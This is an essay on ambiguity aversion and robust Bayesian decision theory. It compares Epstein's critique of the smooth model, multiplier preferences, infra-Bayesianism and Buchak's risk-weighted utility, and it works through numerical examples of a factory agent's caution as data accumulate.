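The smooth model appears to separate what an agent believes about the models (μ) from how much it dislikes ambiguity (φ). If it does, economists could estimate φ from people's choices about urns and use it to explain prices in financial markets. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, used two thought experiments to argue against this separation.

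The first adds a construction urn to Ellsberg's three-colour version. This urn contains one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from it and then fills a second urn with one red ball and two others. The two others are one blue and one green if the label is r, both blue if it is b, and both green if it is g. The player can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball drawn from the second urn.

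Epstein expects players to make Ellsberg's choices for both kinds of bet, so a player who prefers r to b should also prefer "b or g" to "r or g". But the label determines the composition of the second urn. If we treat each composition as a model, the smooth agent gives the labels ordinary probabilities, so it can't make Ellsberg's choices about them. Epstein finds this backwards, because players know less about the labels than about the colours. The chance of blue is at least one in nine, whereas there may be no ball labelled b.

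A variation tests whether the smooth model separates beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity. The construction urn now holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and the player later learns that there are at least 20 each of b and g. A bet on b should become more attractive because the urn is less ambiguous. But by symmetry, each label has a probability of one third both before and after the news. The smooth model can explain the change only with a different φ, which represents the player's attitude to ambiguity, even though that attitude should be the same.

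Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein chose the wrong models. The player is unsure about the contents of the construction urn, so each possible set of contents should be a model. They use six balls, two of them labelled r, which leaves five possibilities for the other four. The chance of blue then ranges from one ninth to five ninths, and the chance of label b from zero to two thirds. If the player treats b and g symmetrically, any strictly concave φ produces Ellsberg's choices for both kinds of bet, and the preferences are stronger for bets on the labels. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two most extreme models, which changes μ but not φ.

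Epstein anticipated this answer and objected that nobody could refute the model if its defenders could redefine the states after every unfavorable result. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the states should include all the information available to the agent, a rule that doesn't depend on the results. This seems a good answer for physical urns, whose possible contents an experimenter can list in advance. But nobody can observe which models an investor considers, and an estimate of φ from market prices depends on which ones the economist assumes.

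The choice of models also determines whether the adversary changes known odds. Suppose the urn is 20% or 80% red, depending on a fair coin flip. If the designer treats these as two models, the agent with κ = 0.01 values the bet on red at $45.57, even though the chance of winning is 50%. Epstein regards this as a mistake in handling known probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues would treat the coin as part of a single model, in which case the agent values the bet at $50.

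Epstein's second experiment uses two urns, each with 50 balls, red and blue in unknown proportions. Two people who have never been in contact fill them separately. An agent can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or toss a coin to choose between the two bets. Epstein sees no reason to prefer the coin toss to either bet alone, because neither bet hedges the other. The maxmin agent is indifferent, since its adversary can make both urns bad. The smooth agent strictly prefers the coin toss. If each bet pays $100 and each urn is independently 20% or 80% red with equal probability, the smooth agent with κ = 0.01 values either bet at $45.57 and the coin toss at $47.76.

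Klibanoff and colleagues think the smooth agent is right, because the toss halves its exposure to each urn, just as an investor can reduce risk by holding two independent shares. They cite a 2011 experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji, which found evidence that ambiguity-averse people do prefer such mixtures. The disagreement grows with the number of independent unknowns. If the agent picks one of 100 such urns at random, the smooth agent values the bet at within five cents of $50, while a maxmin agent whose set allows every urn to be 20% red still values it at $20. For an agent that faces many unrelated unknowns, the smooth model seems more reasonable, provided they really are unrelated. (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko examine a further requirement, that the agent keep to its plans as it learns, in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2022).)

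Siniscalchi points to Mark Machina's examples of plausible choices that are inconsistent with maxmin expected utility, variational preferences and the ambiguity-averse smooth model. Siniscalchi's alternative starts from expected utility under one baseline belief and adjusts it according to how strongly the act depends on each source of ambiguity. Some adjustments make the model equivalent to having an adversary with a penalty, but those that accommodate Machina's examples do not. An agent can therefore be averse to ambiguity without having an implicit adversary of this kind.

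## Does the adversary describe anything the agent believes?

An agent that chooses as though an adversary had raised the probability of tails from 50% to 73% may or may not believe that tails is 73% likely. We can learn little about what it believes from its choices alone, even if it has a single belief and an ordinary utility function.

### What small bets reveal

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, gives state i a probability pᵢ, and will have wealth wᵢ if that state occurs. We offer it a ticket that pays one cent in state i. The gain in expected utility is roughly proportional to pᵢu′(wᵢ), where u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more money. A price of qᵢ cents, paid in every state, costs the agent qᵢ times its average marginal utility. The most it will pay is therefore

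qᵢ = pᵢu′(wᵢ) / Σ pⱼu′(wⱼ).

These prices are never negative and sum to one, so they satisfy the rules for probabilities. People in finance call them risk-neutral probabilities, because an agent that believed them and valued each dollar equally would pay the same prices. Small bets reveal only the product of probability and marginal utility, so they can't distinguish a pessimistic belief from a concave utility function.

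For example, suppose the CARA agent with λ = 0.01 already holds the toss that pays $100 on heads. An extra dollar is worth 2.7 times as much to it on tails as on heads, so it will pay about 73 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. The entropic adversary raised the probability of tails to the same 73%, because its weights exp(−λx) are proportional to CARA marginal utilities.

An experimenter can sometimes avoid this problem by making sure the agent has no stake in the coin. Its wealth is then the same in both states, the marginal utilities cancel, and it will pay 50 cents. But that doesn't help if money is more useful in one state than in another. Suppose a factory agent thinks its supplier has a 10% chance of failing, and each dollar would be worth three times as much to the factory if that happened. The agent will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on failure, as would an agent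 that valued every dollar equally and thought failure was 25% likely.

Larger bets can rule out fixed pessimism. With no stake in the coin, the CARA agent will pay almost 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, but only $37.99 for one that pays $100. A fixed pessimist that puts the probability of heads at 38% would pay 38 cents for the first bet and $38 for the second. Pessimism that varies with the prize is harder to exclude, because the CARA agent's prices also fit an agent that values every dollar equally but treats heads as less likely the bigger the prize. Larger bets can't distinguish the two.

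*Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2015) shows that this problem is general. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences obeying certain axioms fit expected utility with essentially one belief and one utility function. The 2015 paper shows that the same preferences also fit a continuum of other descriptions, in which the probabilities depend on an act's possible outcomes. For example, an agent that pays $50 for the $100 toss could be maximising expected value, or it could have a square-root utility function and optimistically treat heads as 71% likely. Savage's belief is unique only if we assume that the agent uses the same probabilities for every act.

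### Distrust of the model or dislike of risk

Economists face this problem when they try to model people who don't fully trust their own forecasts. In 2001, Hansen and Sargent proposed multiplier preferences, which rank acts by

V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + θ D(Q‖P) }.

Here P is the decision maker's best guess, D is relative entropy, and θ, which sets the adversary's penalty, measures trust in P. An infinite θ gives ordinary expected utility. The decision maker is meant to take other models seriously, but less so the further they are from P.

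By the variational formula for relative entropy, this rule ranks acts in the same order as

E_P[−exp(−u(f)/θ)].

The same preferences can be described without an adversary, as expected utility under the original belief P with a more concave utility function. Strzalecki (2008) concludes in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that the two descriptions are equivalent whenever acts only assign a payoff to each state and no lotteries with known odds are available. In that setting, distrust of the model and extra risk aversion are the same preference.

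In Strzalecki's example, one decision maker has CARA utility and trusts P completely, while another values every dollar equally but distrusts P. With our coin's numbers, the first has λ = 0.01 and the second has θ = 100. Both value the $100 toss at $37.99 and agree about every other gamble on the coin, even though only the second has an adversary, which raises the probability of tails to 73.1%.

There are many intermediate cases as well. Strzalecki notes that any expected-utility agent whose utility has an upper bound also has a multiplier description for every θ. To see what this does to the adversary, add a constant to the CARA agent's utility, which never affects its choices, and write it as −exp(−λx) − c with c ≥ 0. These choices fit a multiplier agent with

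u(x) = −θ ln(exp(−λx) + c),

whose adversary makes each outcome's probability proportional to pᵢ(exp(−λxᵢ) + c). The probability of tails is 73.1% if c is zero, 59.4% if c is one, and close to 50% if c is very large. The agent's choices on the coin are the same in every case, so they reveal neither whether there is an adversary nor how strong it is.

The difference can matter to someone deciding how to help the agent. Convincing the agent beyond doubt that the coin is fair would raise the value of the toss by $12.01 if it values every dollar equally and distrusts P, but would change nothing if it already trusts P. Strzalecki warns that economists who estimate such models may reach different policy recommendations depending on which description they pick.

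### Adding lotteries with known odds

Bets with known odds can distinguish these agents. Let x be the certainty equivalent of a $100 bet on Ellsberg's known urn, and y the certainty equivalent of the same bet on the unknown urn, where P gives each colour a 50% probability. The penalty applies only to the unknown urn. Strzalecki uses x to measure the curvature of the utility function, then the gap x − y to measure θ.

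| Agent | Known urn, x | Unknown urn, y | Gap | Losing colour under the adversary, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA utility, full trust in P | $37.99 | $37.99 | $0 | 50% |
| The agent above with c = 1 | $42.46 | $37.99 | $4.47 | 59.4% |
| Values dollars equally, θ = 100 | $50.00 | $37.99 | $12.01 | 73.1% |

Strzalecki proves that when the choices include lotteries with known odds, multiplier preferences determine P uniquely, and determine u and θ up to a shared choice of units, so doubling u doubles θ. Within the wider class of variational preferences, multiplier preferences are exactly those that obey three of Savage's axioms. The best known is the sure-thing principle, which requires that if two acts pay the same outside some event, changing that shared payoff never changes which act the agent prefers. Relative entropy appears in none of these axioms, and Maccheroni and colleagues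 had doubted that any meaningful axioms would single it out.

A gap between x and y does not by itself show that the agent distrusts P. The agent in the last row ranks bets on the unknown urn by expected utility under P, using the curve −exp(−x/100), and ranks bets on the known urn with a straight line. We can therefore describe it as fully trusting its 50% estimate for both urns but disliking risk more when nobody has told it the odds. Strzalecki calls this second-order risk aversion. The experiment measures how differently the agent treats the two urns, but the difference could come from doubt about the odds or from a preference for one kind of gamble over another.

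### Sets that make claims about the world

Similar questions came up in a discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complicated for them to model in full. Vanessa Kosoy, whom Filan (2021) interviewed about the theory, developed it with Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. Their 2020 online overview, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, gives the example of an agent that may be unable to learn everything about a sequence of bits but can still learn that every other bit is zero. A hypothesis in this theory is a closed convex set of distributions, in this case the set of all distributions in which every other bit is zero.

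The agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set, and "Murphy" is the paper's name for whatever picks that worst case. According to the paper, the agent will do better than its guaranteed minimum if nothing is actually working against it.

Rohin Shah asked in the comments why the theory uses the worst case. He doubted that risk aversion was a sufficient reason, since people's risk aversion is quite different from literal worst-case reasoning. One of the theory's developers replied that the aim is a guarantee, which assuming the best case would not provide. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn which, then in the long run it should get at least the expected utility implied by that hypothesis.

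The developer added that the theory might not be so far from risk aversion after all, because its sets correspond to concave ways of valuing gambles. A later reply went further, proposing that all risk aversion can be read as radical uncertainty about part of the environment, plus an assumption that this part will turn out as badly as possible.

Shah objected that a set of beliefs ought to reflect reality. Suppose the even bits in a sequence come from a fair coin, and the odd bits come from another agent that seems slightly more likely to choose 1. A risk-averse bettor might make a small bet on 1. A bettor with no idea how the other agent chooses might never bet on the odd bits. We could work backwards from the small bet to a set of measures that explains it, but it isn't clear what that set would tell us about the bits.

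A reply gave an example of such a set. Suppose you have half a dollar and can bet any part of it at even odds on whether a bit is 0 or 1. If your set contains only probability distributions and you value each dollar equally, your worst-case value changes linearly with the size of a bet on either outcome, so it is always optimal to bet everything or nothing. If the chance of a 1 ranges from 55% to 65% across the set, it is best to bet the whole half-dollar on 1. If it ranges from 45% to 65%, it is best to bet nothing.

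To get a moderate bet, the reply used a set generated by two measures, 3δ₀ and δ₁. The first puts a weight of three on the outcome 0, and the second puts a weight of one on the outcome 1. If you bet b dollars on 1, you end up with ½ + b if the bit is 1 and ½ − b if it is 0, so the worst case is

min{ 3(½ − b), ½ + b }.

The first term falls as b rises and the second grows, so the best bet is a quarter of a dollar (b = ¼), where the two are equal. This bet has a value of ¾ of a dollar, compared with ½ for not betting and zero for betting everything on 1. Any bet on 0 has a value below ½. The optimal bet is small, like that of Shah's risk-averse bettor.

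A weight of three can't be a probability, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for this set to be true. The thread distinguished two kinds of set. A set made only of probability distributions (called "crisp" in the theory) amounts to a claim that is either true or false. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent gets at least its worst-case value on average, and otherwise there is no guarantee. For the more general sets, the guarantee varies with the true distribution, so the thread compared them to fuzzy sets, which things can belong to by degrees.

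We can work out the guarantee for 3δ₀ and δ₁. Let V be the value of a bet and p the true chance of a 1. The final wealth is at least V if the bit is 1 and at least V/3 if it is 0, so its true average is at least

pV + (1 − p)V/3 = V(1 + 2p)/3.

For the best bet, this is 25 cents if the bit is certain to be 0 and 75 cents if it is certain to be 1. The guarantee holds for every p, so no frequency of 1s could show that the set is wrong.

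This supports Shah's distinction between a set based on the facts and a set that merely rationalises behaviour. A designer can check a crisp set against evidence about the bits, because the set may exclude the true distribution. But if we infer a set from the agent's bets, the agent's satisfaction with those bets is not evidence about the bits. The claim that all risk aversion is radical uncertainty is true as a statement about how we can represent concave valuations, but it is much less convincing as an account of an agent that knows a coin is fair and still prefers $40 to the toss.

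### Can a representation theorem reveal beliefs?

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, doubts that representation theorems can reveal what an agent thinks. The theorems describe a class of behaviour compactly, and formal reasoning from behaviour alone can't establish anything beyond behaviour. Nehring's stronger objection applies even if believing something just means acting as if you believe it. These as-if beliefs are partly arbitrary, because the set of priors in maxmin expected utility can be too large or too small.

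The adversary's set of probabilities is too large to represent the belief of an agent that uses CVaR at level 0.8 on a coin it knows to be fair. The set contains every chance of heads from 37.5% to 62.5%, although the natural candidate for the agent's belief is 50%. Nehring cites Massimo Marinacci for the general point that a maxmin agent may rank all gambles using a single probability distribution.

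The set can also be too small. Suppose an agent values each dollar equally and its worst-case set for red in an unknown urn runs from 40% to 60%, so a $100 bet on either colour is worth $40. Another agent has a wider range in mind, from 30% to 70%, but gives the lowest expected value a weight of only three quarters and the highest a weight of one quarter. It values either bet at

0.75 × $30 + 0.25 × $70 = $40.

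The two agents agree about every bet on the urn's colours. They also agree with an agent that considers every chance of red from 0% to 100% possible and gives the worst case a weight of 60%. We therefore can't tell from these choices whether the agent is moderately ignorant and very cautious, or completely ignorant and less cautious.

Nehring thinks that people who call the maxmin rule paranoid mistake the worst belief for something the agent really believes. If the agent's beliefs are ambiguous, they are the whole set of estimates that the agent can't rule out. The 40% that the adversary chooses for a bet on red is one of these estimates, and 60% is another.

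Nehring would separate beliefs from caution by letting the agent leave some options unranked. The agent prefers one act to another only if the first does better under every belief it finds reasonable, and otherwise suspends judgement. An agent that puts the probability of red anywhere from 30% to 70% would prefer the $100 bet on red to $25, and $75 to the bet, but would not rank the bet against $50. It would be undecided about any amount between $30 and $70, and those limits show its range of beliefs directly. A forced choice would give only the single figure of $40. Nehring admits that people usually find it hard to say where their range of reasonable beliefs ends, so this method needs an agent that can report its indecision accurately.

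### Buchak's reading of rank-dependent weights

In the examples so far, the set might at least represent some doubt the agent has. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) defends a theory in which the reweighting reflects what the agent cares about instead of its doubts. The theory evaluates a gamble using utilities, probabilities and a risk function r, where r(p) measures how much the agent cares about a benefit it would receive in the best share p of states.

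In Buchak's example, someone chooses between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (utility 4), a 29% chance of great success (utility 6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (utility 7). The start-up job's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would slightly prefer it.

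The calculation can be rearranged in steps. The start-up gives a utility of at least 1 for sure, 3 more with a probability of 80%, 2 more with a probability of 30% and 1 more with a probability of 1%. Buchak applies r to each of these probabilities. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

so this person takes the stable job.

We could attribute the decision to an adversary that raises the chance of failure from 20% to 36% and cuts the chance of amazing success from 1% to 0.01%. On Buchak's reading, the person still thinks failure is 20% likely, but gives proportionally less importance to benefits that come in fewer states. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, keeps the same distinction, using a function that maps probabilities to decision weights.

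A good reason to distinguish the adversary's weights from the agent's beliefs is that the weight on an event depends on the prize attached to it. With r(p) = p², heads on a fair coin gets a weight of 25% if heads wins and 75% if heads loses. Moving the prize gives the agent no information about the coin, so it would be odd for its belief about heads to change. The agent is also indifferent between betting on heads and on tails for the same prize, which fits a belief of 50%.

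Buchak proves that preferences obeying certain axioms determine a single probability function, a single risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. We can therefore recover an agent's probabilities from their preferences, if those preferences obey the axioms. But Buchak doesn't think the theorem requires us to treat the three functions as psychologically real. We can also regard them as restatements of the preferences.

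Gumen and colleagues, by contrast, treat distorted probabilities as beliefs even when the odds are known. Some people say they knew they would lose when the chance of losing was only 10%. In Gumen and colleagues' model, such a person understands the stated odds but evaluates their own luck differently. Choices between ordinary lotteries reveal only part of these attitudes, so the researchers would also ask people to rank bets that attach new payoffs to a lottery's outcomes. But someone who believes in bad luck can still report the official 10%. That is the number to use for predicting how often the lottery loses, though the distorted number is useful for predicting what the person will pay.

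### Evidence beyond choices between gambles

We can ask the agent for a forecast. If it says that heads has a 50% chance and then values the toss at $38, the simplest explanation is that it applies caution after forming its belief. However, the forecast must not become another gamble. Suppose we pay the CARA agent $100 × (1 − the squared error of its forecast). If it thinks an event is 80% likely, it does best by reporting 72%, because moving the forecast towards 50% reduces the spread of its payments. If we replace the $100 with $1, its best report is 79.9%.

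Small payments aren't enough to elicit the agent's probability if it already has a stake in the event. An agent that holds the $100 bet on heads should report about 73% for tails, however small the reward for accuracy, because that reward is worth more to it when the coin lands tails. The forecast then reflects probability times marginal utility again. An experimenter should therefore ask about events in which the agent has no stake, or ask without paying and rely on it to be candid.

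With an artificial agent, we can also look at how it computes its choices. A program might store a probability of 50% for heads and compute CVaR with the formula that searches over a threshold t. It would never calculate the adversary's odds, but it would choose as if it had used them. Another program might store 38% for heads and use it in every calculation, so its pessimism would be part of its model of the coin. A neural network is harder to interpret, but if an internal quantity seems to represent the chance of tails, we can test it by changing the prize while keeping the evidence about the coin the same. If the quantity rises from 52.5% to 73.1% when the prize goes from $10 to $100, as the entropic adversary's probability does, it is acting as a decision weight rather than an estimate of how the coin will land.

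The agent's response to data can also help distinguish doubt from a dislike of risk. Doubt about a coin's bias should shrink after the agent watches many fair tosses, but a dislike of risk gives it no reason to value a bet on the coin more highly. Strzalecki mentions a related method, detection error probabilities, which Hansen and Sargent developed with Evan Anderson. These measure how often a statistical test would confuse the reference belief with the adversary's distribution, given a certain amount of data.

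If a coin has either a 50% or a 73.1% chance of tails, the model that better fits the tosses is wrong about 22% of the time after ten tosses, but less than 1% of the time after a hundred. Doubt about the coin's bias is therefore a reasonable explanation for why an agent values the toss at $37.99 after seeing ten tosses. It is a poor explanation if the agent has seen a hundred tosses, about half of them tails, and still won't pay more, unless the agent also doubts that the next toss will be like the others.

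## What does robust Bayesian decision theory add, and what happens to caution as evidence arrives?

In 1984, the statistician James Berger explicitly assumed that nobody can state a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, had already urged analysts to check what happens when they vary the prior within a reasonable neighbourhood. Robust Bayesian decision theory turns that check into a method. The agent updates these alternative priors as data come in, so the theory also shows how caution should change with evidence.

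Suppose a factory agent can run a new process itself or defer to an engineer. Running the process earns $10 if it succeeds and loses $100 if it fails, while deferring earns nothing. If the chance of failure is p, acting is worth

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

dollars on average, so the agent should act when p is below 1/11, or 9.1%. The true failure rate is 5%, which makes acting worth $4.50, but the agent has only a record of trials. At first the record shows 2 failures in 40 trials, and later it shows 20 in 400.

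### From one prior to a range of answers

The Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is a convenient prior for a failure rate. It treats the agent as having already seen *a* failures and *b* successes, so after *f* failures in *n* trials the average estimate is (*a* + *f*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After 2 failures in 40 trials, it gives an estimate of 3/42, or 7.1%. Acting then has an expected value of $2.14, so an ordinary Bayesian acts.

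A robust Bayesian replaces the single prior with a class of priors, updates each by Bayes' rule and looks at the range of answers. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews the main classes. One of the best known, ε-contamination, applies the mixtures from robust statistics to priors. Each member is (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the stated prior and q is a contaminant representing whatever π₀ got wrong. If q can be any distribution, the lowest value of an action before any data arrive is again (1 − ε) × mean + ε × minimum, where the minimum is now the expected payoff under the worst failure rate.

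Once data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever part of the mixture predicted them better. A contaminant that says the process always fails drops out after one success. After 40 trials, the most dangerous contaminant puts all its weight on a failure rate of about 12.75%. At that rate acting loses $4.03 on average, and the rate is close enough to the data to have predicted them 2.92 times as well as the uniform prior did. Acting is still the better choice as long as

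(1 − ε) × 2.14 > ε × 2.92 × 4.03,

which holds for any ε below about 15%. After 400 trials, the most dangerous contaminant predicted the data only about an eighth as well as the uniform prior. Acting is then the better choice unless the contaminant started with more than 98% of the weight.

There are two ways to use such a range. Berger's tradition treats it mainly as a sensitivity check. If ε is 10%, acting is best under every prior in the class after 40 trials, so the analyst doesn't need to settle on an exact prior. If ε is 20%, the value of acting ranges from −$0.46 to $5.54, and the analyst needs more data or a better reason for the prior. Watson and Holmes illustrate such a check with a fictitious decision about whether to fund a vaccine. Leaving things as they are has a slightly lower expected cost than vaccinating, but its bad outcomes are worse. The expected costs are so close that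 a small error in the model could reverse the choice.

The range can also be used to make the decision. Γ-minimax, where Γ is the class of priors, picks the option with the best worst case, so it defers at ε = 20%. The original form evaluates a whole plan before the data arrive, while the conditional version used here takes the worst case over the updated beliefs. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, recall that Γ-minimax won few followers in the 1980s and 1990s because it is hard to check whether a given procedure satisfies it.

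### How large should the class be?

The results depend heavily on the size of the class. Even an ε-contamination class is usually too large if q can be any distribution, so analysts often restrict q, for example to distributions with a single peak.

Watson and Holmes prefer to build the class around the posterior, the agent's belief after updating. Their class contains every distribution within a relative entropy C of it. The worst member is the posterior tilted exponentially towards the models under which the action does badly. If the posterior is roughly a bell curve with standard deviation s, shifting it by a distance d takes d²/(2s²) of relative entropy, so the worst estimate is

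mean + s√(2C).

In the factory example, allowing for the skew of the actual posterior, reversing the decision takes a radius of about 0.1 after 40 trials and about 4 after 400 trials.

It is hard to tell whether a radius of 0.1 is large. Breuer and Csiszár say the radius "has to be chosen by hand", with larger values where the model is less certain. Watson and Holmes suggest simulating draws from the posterior and checking how the tilt reweights them. If a handful of draws ends up with nearly all the weight, the radius is too large. Robert and Rousseau find relative-entropy balls too abstract for intuition to help, and prefer to limit a quantity the analyst understands. In the factory this is easy, because someone can ask the engineer whether a failure rate of 9.1% is believable. Robert and Rousseau also suggest admitting only posteriors that can predict the data the agent saw.

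An agent learns very slowly if its class of priors is too wide. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose priors for a coin run from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1). If the factory agent used that class, its estimates of the failure rate would run from 2.1% to 72.1% after 40 trials and from 4.2% to 23.8% after 400. If failures continued at 5%, a worst-case agent would need about 2,200 trials before it acted. If the class contained every Beta prior, the range would stay at 0% to 100% however many trials there were, because some prior is always strong enough to outweigh the data. Philosophers call this inertia.

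Peden and colleagues also simulated how well such agents do. Each agent played 1,000 successive games, seeing four more coin tosses before each one and then betting on heads, betting on tails or abstaining. The coins' chance of heads ranged from 10% to 90%. For every coin, an ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior did at least as well as the agents with sets of priors, and it did better when the coin was strongly biased. A faster updating rule, which discards priors that predicted the data much worse than the best one, made no significant difference.

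The simulation is weak evidence against worst-case rules, though. The agents with sets of priors gave their best expected payoff three times the weight of their worst, because this rule had done better than the alternatives in earlier tests. Agents were also scored on average profit in games with small stakes, where there is little to gain from avoiding a disaster.

### Which kinds of caution fade?

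The factory agent's caution can enter at several points in the calculation. In the table below, the neutral agent has a uniform prior and the fixed pessimist has a Beta(10, 10) prior, as if it had already seen ten failures in twenty trials. The other three agents also start with a uniform prior. One takes the worst failure rate in its 95% credible interval, which leaves 2.5% of the posterior on either side. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent similarly takes a worst case over the models that still have high posterior probability. The last two use conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.5. One applies it to the possible failure rates and the other to the outcomes.

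| Agent | Failure rate it acts on, 40 trials | Value of acting | Failure rate it acts on, 400 trials | Value of acting | Value if it knew the rate was 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral Bayesian | 3/42 = 7.1% | $2.14, acts | 21/402 = 5.2% | $4.25, acts | $4.50, acts |
| Fixed pessimist | 12/60 = 20% | −$12.00, defers | 30/420 = 7.1% | $2.14, acts | $4.50, acts |
| Worst case over the 95% interval | 16.5% | −$8.19, defers | 7.6% | $1.64, acts | $4.50, acts |
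| CVaR over failure rates | 10.2% | −$1.20, defers | 6.1% | $3.29, acts | $4.50, acts |
| CVaR over outcomes | 2 × 7.1% = 14.3% | −$5.71, defers | 2 × 5.2% = 10.4% | −$1.49, defers | −$1.00, defers |

Each value is 10 − 110p, where p is the failure rate. The interval agent sets p to the upper end of the credible interval, and the agent that applies CVaR to failure rates sets p to the average rate over the worse half of the posterior.

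The first four agents all end up valuing the process at $4.50. They are cautious because they are unsure which failure rate is correct, and the trials resolve that uncertainty. After 40 trials, the uniform prior still leaves a 27% chance that the failure rate is above 9.1%, so there is a case for waiting. After 400 trials, the chance is about 0.15%.

More data reduces an agent's caution about which model is right, but not its caution about chance. The agent in the last row keeps deferring however much data it sees, because its adversary doubles the chance of failure no matter how well the agent knows that chance. A known 5% counts as 10%.

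Caution about chance does not always lead to refusal. With CVaR at level α, the agent eventually acts if 5%/α is below 9.1%, which requires α to be above 0.55. At α = 0.6, the agent treats a known 5% chance as 8.3% and values acting at $0.83. It makes the same choice as the neutral Bayesian, but it will always value the process at $3.67 less.

A fixed pessimist learns more slowly the more firmly it holds its prior. If failures continue at 5%, the Beta(10, 10) agent starts to act after 200 trials, slightly later than the interval agent. A Beta(1000, 1000) agent has the same initial average estimate of 50% but needs 20,000 trials.

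The pessimist and the interval agent make the same choices in the table, but only the pessimist would overpay for insurance. After 40 trials, the pessimist would pay up to $20 for a contract that pays $100 if the process fails, while the interval agent would pay about $1.50.

### Applying a risk measure to models

The fourth and fifth agents in the table both use CVaR, but they apply it to different uncertainties. The fourth averages over chance to get the expected payoff for each possible failure rate, then takes CVaR over the posterior on those rates. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, analyse this approach for decisions made in stages, with either CVaR or the entropic risk measure. The entropic version is a form of the smooth model.

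They prove that, under some technical conditions, the optimal policy is the one an ordinary Bayesian would follow with a more pessimistic prior. In their example, a statistician has to decide whether a coin's chance of success is 1/3 or 2/3. Each extra toss adds 1 to the loss, and a wrong decision adds 10. The statistician starts out giving 1/3 a probability of 10% but, under the entropic measure with a coefficient of 0.1, should plan as if that probability were 23.2%. Deciding at once on 2/3 would add a loss of 10 if wrong, so the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of being wrong by exp(0.1 × 10) = 2.72. This raises them from 1/9 to 0.302, a probability of 23.2%.

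So for one problem planned in advance, caution about models can produce the same behaviour as a fixed pessimistic prior. But that prior depends on the problem, like the least favourable priors discussed earlier. Here it moves towards 50%, where the statistician is least sure which decision is right.

A bank may also want to be cautious about known odds, for instance because a regulator requires it to use CVaR. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) combines both kinds of caution with Bayesian learning. Its three separate inputs are a risk measure for known odds, a posterior over models, and the agent's degree of aversion to doubt about the models.

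The obvious way to combine these, averaging the CVaR under each model, rewards doubt. Suppose a process earns $10 or loses $100, and the agent is certain the chance of failure is 50%. CVaR at level 0.5 covers only the failures, so the process is worth −$100. Now suppose the agent thinks the process either always works or always fails, with equal probability. CVaR is $10 under the first model and −$100 under the second, for an average of −$45. The overall chance of failure is still 50%, yet the agent values the process more highly because it knows less. Van Oosten and Wang point out that a bank could reduce its required capital this way by claiming to be very unsure of its models.

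Their solution is to turn the posterior into an ambiguity set and take the worst case of the risk measure over that set. With two outcomes and a CVaR-style attitude to doubt, the set is an interval from the average of the posterior's lowest share to the average of its highest share. At level 0.5, the factory agent's interval is 25% to 75% before any trials, 4.1% to 10.2% after 40, and 4.3% to 6.1% after 400. The fourth row of the table gives the upper ends of the last two intervals. In a simulation with a 60% chance of one outcome, Van Oosten and Wang found that such intervals were close to ordinary credible intervals.

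They also prove that if the posterior concentrates on the true model, the set shrinks to that model. The agent's valuation then approaches the value its risk measure would give if the odds were known, provided that small changes in the distribution change the measure only slightly. An agent that uses CVaR both for chance outcomes and for uncertainty about the model will therefore lose its caution about the model but remain averse to risk in the outcomes.

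### When every model is wrong

All of this assumes that one of the models is right. The factory agent assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. Suppose the trials took place only on ordinary days, when the failure rate is 5%, but one working day in ten is a hard day, when it is 50%. The overall failure rate is then

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%,

and acting loses 45 cents on average. The more trials the agent sees, the surer it becomes of the 5%. The first four agents in the table would all start acting, and would find out about their mistake only from failures on the job.

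Robert and Rousseau object that a relative-entropy ball of fixed radius covers a smaller range of answers as data accumulate and the posterior narrows. The decision will then look robust even if the model is badly wrong, which they call a "fake impression of robustness". But the narrowing also makes caution fade when the model is right, so a designer can't simply get rid of the narrowing.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treat the fear that every model is wrong as a separate attitude. They distinguish structured models, which the agent has positive reasons to consider, from unstructured ones, which serve only to represent possible errors. In the version based on relative entropy, the value of an action is

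V = min over M of min over Q of { E_Q[payoff] + θ D(Q‖M) }.

Here M ranges over the structured models, Q can be any distribution, and θ sets the penalty for moving Q away from M. The outer minimum represents ambiguity aversion and the inner one represents fear of misspecification. If θ is infinite, the unstructured models, which the authors call a "protective belt", drop out and the rule becomes a worst case over the structured models. If there is only one structured model, the rule gives the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent.

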